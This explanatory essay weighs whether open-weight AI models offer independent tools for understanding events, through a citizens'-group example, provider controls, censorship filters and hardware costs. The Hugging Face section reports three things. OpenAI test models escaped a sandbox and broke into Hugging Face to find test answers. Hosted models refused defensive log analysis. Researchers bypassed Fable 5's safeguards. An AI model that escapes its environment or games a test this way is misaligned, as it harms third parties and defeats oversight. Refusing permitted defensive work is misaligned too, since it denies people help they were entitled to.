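# Whether open-weight AI models provide independent tools for making sense of events

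## What would make an AI model an independent tool for understanding events?

Anyone can download an open-weight AI model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and run the model themselves. Most people instead use hosted models, sending questions over the internet to a provider, the organisation that runs the model on its own machines. The provider is often also the developer, the organisation that trained the model. As people use hosted models to follow the news or read official documents, developers come to stand between them and events, including some that concern the developers themselves. Open-weight models may offer a way around this, depending on what "independent" means, because a model can be independent in some senses but not others.

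### What a developer trains and what it publishes

The models in question are large language models, which produce text. Developers train them in two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, which values it expresses and what it refuses to answer or help with. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use the assistant Claude, outlines a common method. People compare or rate answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, then uses its predictions as the reward when training the first model. Many developers now add artificial examples that they generate from a written specification of good behaviour.

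Both stages of training adjust the same set of numbers, so a user can't delete the model's opinions as a separate file. Every copy includes the preferences, framings and refusals the model learned in training (its inherited values), though later training may weaken them. Further training of an existing model, often by someone other than its developer, is called fine-tuning. It is called distillation if the model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another model (the teacher).

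A developer can publish more than a model's weights. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit behind the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system without asking permission. The developer must therefore release the complete code for training and running the model as well as the weights, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition on existing models found that Google's T5 met it, as did Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups, while Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

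The definition still lets a developer withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, provided it describes them in detail. That makes it looser than "fully open", which means that a model is published with its training data, training code and weights. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, objects that training data is how a model gets programmed, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need the original data. Both seem right about different tasks. One can fine-tune a model without knowing what data it was trained on, but one would want that data to find out where a slant came from.

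### A citizens' group with too much to read

Sensemaking is gathering, interpreting and checking information to understand what is happening. Guan and Rieh (2026) review several accounts of it in *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*. In Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card's account, people move back and forth between two loops, one for gathering and filtering material and one for building and revising an explanation that fits it. Gary Klein and colleagues add that the explanation people already hold affects what they count as relevant evidence.

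Suppose a citizens' group wants to know how an AI company influences public policy. It has thousands of documents, including lobbying registers, consultation responses, ministers' diaries, emails from freedom-of-information requests, and lists of grants to think tanks. No volunteer will read them all, so the group uses a model to sort and summarise them, flag phrases that appear first in a company submission and then in a draft bill, and eventually propose an account of what happened.

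Each of those steps involves choices. Guan and Rieh warn that users may lose sight of how an AI system selected and weighed its sources, and what it left out. Someone who receives a finished synthesis is mostly judging whether it sounds plausible, rather than building an explanation from the evidence. *Who's Sense is This?* (Cheng and Houben, 2026) cites research on human teams in which one member's early insight drew the others towards it before anyone had checked it properly. The paper argues, without an experiment of its own, that an AI's early insight could do the same. If the first summaries treat the company's submissions as technical advice rather than lobbying, the group may well file the next two thousand documents the same way.

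### When the subject is AI itself

A slanted summary is a problem on any subject, but it is more awkward when the subject is the growing influence of AI, because the model is then part of what it is summarizing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how that influence could grow across a whole society. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and the institutions need people. A government that lives on income tax needs citizens who earn, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them, which the paper treats as a small existing example of the pattern.

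If AI can do people's work and thinking more cheaply, the need for people fades, and their votes and purchases have less influence. This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend some of that profit on shaping policy and public opinion, which brings them more profit. The tobacco industry's long campaign is the paper's precedent for economic power influencing both.

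Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and historical parallels, not measurements. One can find the intermediate steps plausible and still doubt that they end in a permanent loss of human influence and possibly extinction. They are not sure that people would notice the process and stop it. Growth figures could look strong throughout. Decisions inside an automated government might become too complex for people to review, and any review "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition". In their more extreme scenarios, people understand the world largely through networks of AI systems that serve other ends. An AI tool for examining an institution can fail without anyone tampering with it if whatever distorts the institution also distorts the tool.

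They want researchers to track, among other things, the part AI plays in lobbying, which is close to what the citizens' group is attempting. If the group uses a hosted assistant from the company it is studying, that company decides which version answers, what the assistant will decline to discuss and how it tends to describe its maker. The company need not be acting in bad faith. Cheng and Houben raise a milder, commercial version of this worry when they ask whether a travel assistant might favour brands that the AI company sponsors, though they report no actual case. None of this is an argument against using AI at all, since without it the group would probably have to leave most of its thousands of documents unread.

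### The case for open weights, and who makes it

On July 24, 2026, a group of technology companies published an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories. They describe open-weight models as ones "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". An organisation that runs a model itself keeps control of its data and avoids depending on a single provider. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure" because these models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine an open one. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

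For the citizens' group, that concession is half the attraction. Nobody can withdraw the copy on its disk.

The signatories have money at stake. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reports that the letter came a week after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He also notes that wider adoption of AI through open models would sell more of Nvidia's chips. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off government limits and reports that 235 companies had signed by August 2. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Amazon, Google, OpenAI, AMD, Intel and many firms that rent out computing power. A customer who switches from a closed model to an open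 one still needs chips and usually a data centre. Mozilla and the non-profit research group EleutherAI also signed, however, so sales cannot be the whole explanation.

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), critics including the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety concerns to defend its business. In Anthropic's reply, Amodei denied ever having advocated a ban. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and he counted the impossibility of withdrawing them as a danger, but he agreed that they give customers greater control. On that point, two camps with opposite commercial interests say the same thing, which is worth more than either saying it alone. (Both texts are also exactly the sort of document the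 citizens' group would have in its pile.)

### Five kinds of independence

A group can have more control over a model and still depend on others. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to calling AI systems simply open or closed. They divide a system into eight components, including computing hardware, data, weights, the provider's standing instructions to the model and the people who build it, and argue that each can be open to a different degree. A group that wants to rely on a model also has to distinguish at least five ways in which it would depend on someone else.

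Control over operation means deciding when the model runs, which version runs, and who sees what goes into it. With a hosted model, the provider decides. It receives whatever the group uploads, including any leaked e-mails, and it may replace the model partway through, so that one version classifies the first thousand documents and a slightly different one classifies the rest. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy, stable access and an unchanging version among the benefits of running a model on local hardware. It also reports that in early 2025 the largest Llama 3.1 model needed at least eight graphics processors at about $25,000 each, although some small models could run on a personal computer. A group that rents machines instead shares control with their owner.

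How thoroughly the group can inspect a model depends on what it has access to. Anyone can test a hosted model's answers. With the weights, the group (or a researcher helping it) can also study the model's internal workings and repeat a test on an unchanged model as often as it likes. For example, it could replace the company's name with a competitor's in 500 documents and see whether the summaries become friendlier. An audit is a systematic examination of a model's behaviour, internal workings or training data by people who did not build it. But the weights are just numbers and don't include a list of the training data, so the group would need the data itself to find out whether it contained the company's own press releases.

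Independence also depends on being able to modify the model, which in practice mostly means fine-tuning it. If the model refuses to summarise allegations against named officials, or misinterprets the jargon in a lobbying register, a group can train it further on examples of what it wants. With a hosted model, the group can do this only as far as the provider allows. Knowing what to change is harder, because a slant in the summaries, unlike a refusal, may go unnoticed for months.

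Independence of origin concerns whose data and values went into the model. If the group downloads an open-weight model from the company it is investigating, it has full control over the tool, but that company chose how to train it. Most open-weight models come from large firms that disclose little about their data, so the group may have trouble judging how much this matters. Distillation makes origin harder to trace, because a student model from one developer can inherit traits from another developer's teacher model. A model's independence also depends on the question. A Chinese developer may have no stake in how its model describes an American company's lobbying, but may have to follow state rules about how it describes the Chinese government.

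Independence of error matters once the group uses a second model to check the first. Suppose there are 3,000 documents and each model misreads one in ten. If the mistakes are independent, both models misread about 30 documents, and the other mistakes show up as disagreements that a volunteer can look into. If the mistakes coincide completely, both models misread the same 300 documents, and the group can't find any of the mistakes by comparing the models. Mistakes that different models tend to make on the same questions are called correlated errors. Two models can have them even if different developers made them, for instance because both were trained on the same web pages.

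A model can have one kind of independence without another. A downloaded copy of the company's own model gives the group control, inspection and modification, but not independence of origin. A rival's hosted model has independence of origin, since the rival has no reason to flatter the company and perhaps some reason to do the opposite, but the group cannot control, inspect or modify it. If the group uses an open-weight model on a provider's servers, researchers can examine the weights, but the provider can still read the documents. A fully open model from a research institute, with training data that anyone can search, might still repeat a mistake that every other model learned from the same newspaper archive.

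Compared against these five, the letter is mainly a case for control, inspection and modification. Its signatories do not address whose values a downloaded model carries. Their argument about single points of failure does not resolve the problem of error either, because a thousand organisations running private copies of the same weights will tend to make the same mistakes.

### The user's part

Even a model that was independent in all five ways would not guarantee independent judgement in the people using it. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* and two of whom are at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. The classifiers rated 0.076 per cent as having severe potential to leave the user with a distorted picture of reality. The rate including milder cases and other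 kinds of harm, such as handing moral judgements over to the assistant, was about 5 per cent in conversations on society and culture, the category nearest to the citizens' group, and under 1 per cent in those on software development.

In the distorting conversations, the assistant emphatically agreed with what the user already believed far more often than it made things up, which was rare. Users built on that agreement and came back for more, and few tested what they were told. They gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion than to the average conversation.

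The figures come from one provider's users, with each conversation assessed separately. They measure the potential for harm, and direct signs of actual harm were even rarer. Other models may do better or worse, but the pattern doesn't seem to depend on where a model runs. A group that already suspects the company of bribing a minister could get the same eager agreement from a copy running on its own computer.

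*How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026), a study of AI support for group discussions, suggests two safeguards: leaving the final interpretation to people, and linking the system's output to the original data with a reason for each step. The citizens' group can apply these mostly through routine checks. If the model flags a clause in the bill as possibly coming from the company's submission, a member reads both documents before the group repeats the claim.

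## What control does a provider lose when people run their own copy?

A provider that hosts a model can withdraw access, change the model, filter what goes in and comes out, set rules for use, and log what people ask. These controls work because the model runs on the provider's machines, so a group that runs the weights on its own computers escapes nearly all of them. The licence may still restrict what the group does with the model, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover a breach and go to court. Many people instead buy access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, which then holds most of the controls that the developer gave up.

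| Control | Closed model, run by its developer | Open-weight model, run by a hosting company | Open-weight model, run by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing access | The developer can do this at any time | The host can, but another host may offer the same weights | No provider can |
| Changing the model | The developer decides | The host decides, though users can compare its answers with those of the published weights | The user decides |
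| Filtering questions and answers | The developer can add filters | The host can add filters | Only the user can add filters |
| Setting rules for use | The developer can close accounts | The host can close accounts, and the licence applies | The licence applies |
| Logging questions | The developer receives everything | The host receives everything | Questions stay on the user's machines |

The filters in the table are separate programs around the model, unlike the refusals in its weights.

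### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It also gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on June 12 to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Its other models kept working.

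The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in describing the Amazon finding as minor. It objected to the recall but complied. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison (2026). Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on July 1, after nearly three weeks.

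When users got the service back, it included a new Anthropic classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The classifier blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks something, the user is notified and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round its safeguards. Users had met the withdrawal and all of these measures within about three weeks of Fable 5's release.

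If the citizens' group had been halfway through its documents on June 12, it would have had to wait or finish with another model. But an order to a developer has no effect on weights already on someone's disk. A government could still forbid people to use them, but it would have to enforce the ban user by user. The developer might also stop publishing new versions, and the group's copy would gradually become outdated.

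A provider can also use these controls to shut out an attacker or fix a fault for everyone at once. People who run their own copy lose this protection and have to find out about faults and fix them themselves.

### Filters outside the weights

Anthropic's classifier looks for dangerous requests about hacking, which a group reading lobbying registers would rarely make. Other filters target political content. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined five chat services in March 2025: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. Chinese regulations require such services to "uphold the core socialist values" and to avoid content that may harm national security. The researchers expected the companies to add older kinds of filters, such as those on Chinese messaging apps, because training a model to refuse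 is too unreliable to satisfy rules the state enforces strictly.

The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to write 80 potentially sensitive questions, then translated them to get 240 across English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They used an automated browser to submit every question to each service five times. They also intercepted and decrypted the traffic between the browser and the service, so they could compare what the service sent with what a user would have seen.

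What the service sent to the browser could differ a good deal from what the screen showed. When asked who leads China, Qwen's service sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content. A separate filter had hidden the model's answer.

Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. All five services blocked some questions before the model began to answer, and some answers while the model was producing them or afterwards. Three also stopped after searching the web but before answering. Blocks on questions were very consistent. Four services, for example, blocked the question of what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 every time it was asked in either form of Chinese. Services were erratic in blocking answers. Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question,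 only 29 recurred in all five runs. That fits a filter that reacts to the wording of the answer, which changes between runs.

A user often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or the chat service. DeepSeek's blocks on questions came with no warning, and the researchers needed the traffic records to distinguish them from refusals by the model. Doubao could write most of an answer and then break off with an apology that looked like part of the reply. Someone studying a model through its developer's chat service may therefore attribute the service's behaviour to the model, or the reverse.

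DeepSeek-V3, the model behind one of the five services, has published weights, and a person who runs them avoids the service's filters. Ablove and colleagues did not test downloaded copies, so their results don't show how often the model alone would refuse or give the official line. The hidden answers do show that the service at least sometimes blocked answers the model had produced. The companies have since replaced these models and may have changed their filters too.

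### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a large public repository of AI models and datasets, encountered a filter while investigating a security breach, and finished the investigation with a model on its own machines. Over several days, AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

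Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring had raised the alarm, and its security team then had to read a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, many of them failed attempts and some of them decoys. The team first tried leading hosted models. Analysing the log meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work" according to Hugging Face's longer account of July 27. Two weeks before the break-in became public, Anthropic had said that it set Fable 5's filters to block ambiguous security requests, including some that might be defensive. The refusals therefore seem to have resulted from a deliberate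 policy.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own infrastructure. Agents built on the model went through the full log, reconstructed the order of events, worked out which credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company's systems. An instructor at SANS, a security training organisation, who teaches a course on local open-weight models says privacy is probably the biggest reason to use them, and also cites lower costs on large volumes of data. That privacy depends on the security of the machines running the model, and intruders had just broken into Hugging Face's systems.

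Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it when it published its first account on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own. It had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, with their refusals reduced for the purpose. The models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI realised only on July 20 that the attack was the same incident it was investigating internally.

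Investigators who run their own model can avoid sending evidence to an AI company that may be involved. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to an OpenAI model that week, it would have given the evidence to the company whose models had broken in, without either side knowing. GLM-5.2 did not identify the culprit, however. OpenAI's own investigation did, using records that Hugging Face did not have. A group that runs its own model controls the analysis but still can't see the records a company keeps private.

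This single case is limited evidence. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun reconstructing the attack "with their own open-source models" before the two companies made contact, but the claims about the speed and quality of the work come only from Hugging Face. It doesn't report how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made, and it compares the model with the time such work normally takes, not with a hosted model that had permission to help. Hugging Face's business is open models, so it has an interest in the story, although it adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and says it shared its experience with the providers. The refusals also concerned attack material, so they provide little evidence of how hosted models treat political documents.

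Providers can make exceptions. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. This solves the practical problem for organisations the provider trusts, but the provider still decides whom to trust, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face after the emergency. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before they need it.

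The company still depended on others after switching. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points to the odd result that an American model attacked an American company, which then defended itself with a Chinese model.

### The machines

GLM-5.2 also illustrates what it takes to run a strong model. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. NVIDIA (2026), which publishes a compressed version, lists 753 billion. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, accounts for both figures. It counts 753.3 billion parameters in the published file and treats 744 billion as the developer's headline figure.

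At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the weights of a 744-billion-parameter model take up 1,488 gigabytes of memory, or about 1.5 terabytes. At 4 bits (half a byte), they take up 372 gigabytes. The higher parameter count gives 377 gigabytes, which makes no practical difference. The machine also needs memory for the text it is working on.

Z.ai also lists 40 billion "active" parameters, which can make GLM-5.2 sound much smaller than it is. GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its specialised parts, or experts, for each token (a word or part of a word). This saves computation, but all the weights have to stay available because the next token may need different experts.

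Quantization means storing each number with fewer bits. NVIDIA's version uses 4 bits only for the model's experts and keeps the rest at higher precision, so it needs somewhat more than 372 gigabytes. NVIDIA's sample setup spreads it across eight data-centre processors. It scores about the same as the 8-bit version, with 89.4 against 89.5 per cent on hard science questions and 70.1 against 69.4 on recalling information from long documents. NVIDIA did not test whether compression changes how the model describes a company or a government, so a group concerned about this would have to compare the versions itself.

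Solaiman and colleagues gave a price of about $25,000 per processor for early 2025, so eight would cost about $200,000, plus electricity and someone to maintain them. There are cheaper options. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether organisations without such servers had any alternative, and another replied that four of Nvidia's Spark desktop computers could run GLM-5.2 well enough for forensic work. Four Sparks have 512 gigabytes of memory in total, so the model's 4-bit weights would fit, but the commenter gave no measurements. Much smaller models need no special equipment. In November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8, with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. Its weights take about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

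### Renting instead

Most groups will give up the idea of running their own servers once they see what a host charges. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the hosted price of GLM-5.2 as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Suppose the citizens' group has 3,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each and wants a 300-token summary of each. The 15 million input tokens would cost $21 and the 900,000 output tokens about $4. The group could repeat the job 8,000 times before spending as much as eight processors cost.

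*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled at the end of March. Much open-weight use therefore involves a provider, and a government can send that provider an order like the one Anthropic received.

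A group using an open-weight model can leave its provider and keep using the same model, whereas a closed model may not be available anywhere else. The group can move to a host in another country, or rent bare machines and install the model itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud processors when it evaluated the model in spring 2026. A group could also divide its material, sending published registers to a cheap host and keeping leaked e-mails on a laptop with a weaker model.

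### Skills and current information

Poor settings can make a capable model look weak. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and checked that it could reproduce one of the developer's published test results before trusting its own. A volunteer who downloads a quantized copy from a stranger's page and keeps the default settings probably won't run such a check, and may never find out why the summaries are poor.

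The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2026) reviewed studies of AI in investigative journalism and found that money, missing skills, language barriers and reliance on outside infrastructure all limit who adopts the tools. Open weights remove the need for the developer's permission but do little about most of these obstacles. They may increase the need for skills, because people who run their own copy don't have a hosted service's staff to keep it running.

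A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training, so it has to search for recent news. Among the Chinese services in the 2025 study, Qwen completed a web search for 98 per cent of the questions it did not block at the start, Baidu-Chat for 89 per cent and DeepSeek for 15 per cent. DeepSeek answered 88 per cent of the questions for which it skipped the search, but only 22 per cent of those for which it completed one. Searching may have led to some of the blocks, but the services may also have searched more often on the more sensitive questions.

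A person who runs a model at home avoids that filter but still needs someone's index to search the web. The search engine's operator sees the queries, decides which pages come first and can end the service, much as a model provider can. A small organisation can't realistically index the web itself, but it can index its own files, which is mostly what the citizens' group would be doing. The group would need the outside engine for questions such as whether the minister has resigned since the latest document in its files.

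### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best hosted ones, but estimates of the gap vary with the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate. It finds the day on which a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of AI progress. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

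CAISI (2026) gave a larger estimate in May, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and some were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for them. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 44 and 78.

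An eight-month gap can mean a large difference in performance. CAISI also places models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and that 460-point difference makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times higher (3 to the power of 2.3). On a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

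Open-weight models show similar lags on hacking tests. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) ranked GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, first among open-weight models. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a larger gap when models had to chain many steps into a complete operation than when they had a narrow task. Clark suspects that open-weight models can look strong while generalising less well.

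If that holds outside security, the citizens' group would notice it more in long tasks than in narrow ones. Sorting a letter into "lobbying" or "other" is narrow, but following one clause through four years of drafts, submissions and meetings takes many steps, and an early mistake spoils the rest. None of these tests measures either job. GLM-5.2 was behind the frontier when Hugging Face used it, but the company said it was good enough. A weaker model that does the work is more useful than a stronger one that refuses, at least when someone checks the output.

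The lags are also for the largest open-weight models. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights alone would take up about 550 gigabytes if stored at 4 bits each. A group that chooses a model small enough to run on a laptop will probably be further behind.

### What people have done with self-run models

Outside security, the documented results are modest. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (2025) tested small models on ordinary newsroom hardware to protect confidential data and editorial independence. The system was used to turn environmental impact reports and academic papers into a briefing and to search a collection of legal and business documents for possible story leads, linking every claim to its source document. The models achieved high citation accuracy and produced useful syntheses, but the trial covered only two collections and did not lead to a published story.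 Reporters can use accurate citations to check what the model included, but not to find what it left out.

Investigative journalists have longer experience with models trained for one narrow purpose. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) describes systems that pick out passports in leaked files, with journalists then discarding the false matches. It also describes systems that search satellite images for illegal mines or hidden airstrips. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used machine learning on medical-device data for its 2018 *Implant Files* investigation. These projects are good evidence that newsrooms can use machine learning with people checking the results. They provide less evidence about general-purpose language models, which interpret documents as well as find them.

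Reporters are still learning when a local language model is worth the effort. A session for investigative journalists at the Dataharvest (2026) conference in May covered the pros and cons with real examples. Documented cases are harder to find in public deliberation, where a citizens' assembly might want to summarise its members' views without sending them to a company.

Government offices can use local models too. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* tests how well one finds passages that record officials' internal deliberations, which American law allows agencies to withhold when they answer freedom-of-information requests. PulseAugur's *Local LLM classifies sensitive government documents, matching commercial models*, an AI-written summary, reports that the local model did about as well as commercial ones. An office could use it to answer requests faster without showing unreleased files to an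 outside provider. The citizens' group might then get its e-mails sooner, with the redactions chosen by the same kind of model it plans to use to read them.

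## Who trains open-weight models, and what do they disclose?

A citizens' group that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines still depends on Z.ai, which chose the model's training text and decided which answers counted as good. To judge how independent the model's origins are, the group would want to know who made these choices, under what pressures, and how much of the record is public.

### The developers behind the most used models

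The strongest open-weight model at the end of 2026 is Chinese. Raschka reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4, scores 337 on a progress index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 323 for Amazon Ergo, which followed on December 1. Before those two releases, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 highest among open-weight models. For most of the year, there were few strong American models. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* names only Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines, as exceptions to Chinese dominance at the top. Other American releases, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, tend to be smaller and easier to run locally.

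Alibaba's Qwen models lead by downloads, with about 2.045 billion from Hugging Face in 2026 through mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT). Alibaba's own figure is above 3 billion because it includes other platforms.

These download counts are only a rough measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model file, including those from automated software tests, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it on a thousand servers may count once (Lambert and Brand, 2026, *The ATOM Report*). About three-quarters of the downloads the report tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and Qwen's lead depends heavily on those smaller models. Among large models, the American gpt-oss-120B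 and Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times the download benchmark for their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell below it.

DeepSeek does much better on usage. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different hosts, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to November 22. Two DeepSeek models accounted for 80.4 trillion of them, or 38 per cent, by the figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026). The total includes closed models but leaves out developers' own services, most cloud platforms and models people run themselves. Nobody has a count of that last kind of use, which matters most here.

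A model's name may not reveal its developer either. Lambert and Brand found that by February 2026, 69 per cent of new fine-tuned or adapted models on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. If the citizens' group picks a small model that a volunteer has tuned for legal documents, there is a good chance that Alibaba pretrained it.

### Why companies give models away

Training a strong model is expensive. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," though Amazon has since released open-weight models. RedMonk describes open weights as a tactic to support some other business. Nvidia sells chips, IBM sells consulting, and Alibaba and Google rent out computers. Meta and Google can also pay for models out of advertising.

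Moonshot has no such business to rely on. It stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that releasing the weights lets other companies run the model in their data centres, so Moonshot reaches more users without owning the machines. American limits on chip exports make this more attractive. Moonshot can still sell access to its own hosted version.

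Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond DeepSeek* that researchers at Chinese laboratories also see open releases as a way to gain credibility abroad, and that competition pushed even Baidu, long a defender of closed models, to publish weights in June 2025. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and RedMonk describes an $8 billion national fund that helps to subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that state support has contributed substantially to the models' success but is not the only cause, and they see no guarantee that the support will last.

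None of these motives requires a company to keep publishing its best work, and a company's policy can change within months. Meta, known for its open-weight Llama models, released Muse Spark in spring 2026 as a closed model, calling it "not suitable for open sourcing". In August it announced a smaller distilled version for download. On October 15 it published the weights for Muse Spark itself, in the version that PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as 1.2. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model has 816 billion parameters and can run on high-end Apple desktops. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta by then had a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary.

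Like OpenAI and Google, Meta now publishes a good model and holds back a better one. The published model may also differ from the hosted version. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release, according to *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026). Researchers who test the published model therefore can't assume that their results hold for the Muse Spark people use through Meta's services.

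Chinese developers have also begun to tighten their terms. RedMonk notes that Kimi K3 has a more restrictive licence than its predecessor, and that Alibaba put its 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model under a standard open-source licence but limited commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. These changes don't affect copies of earlier versions that people already have.

### What a release publishes and withholds

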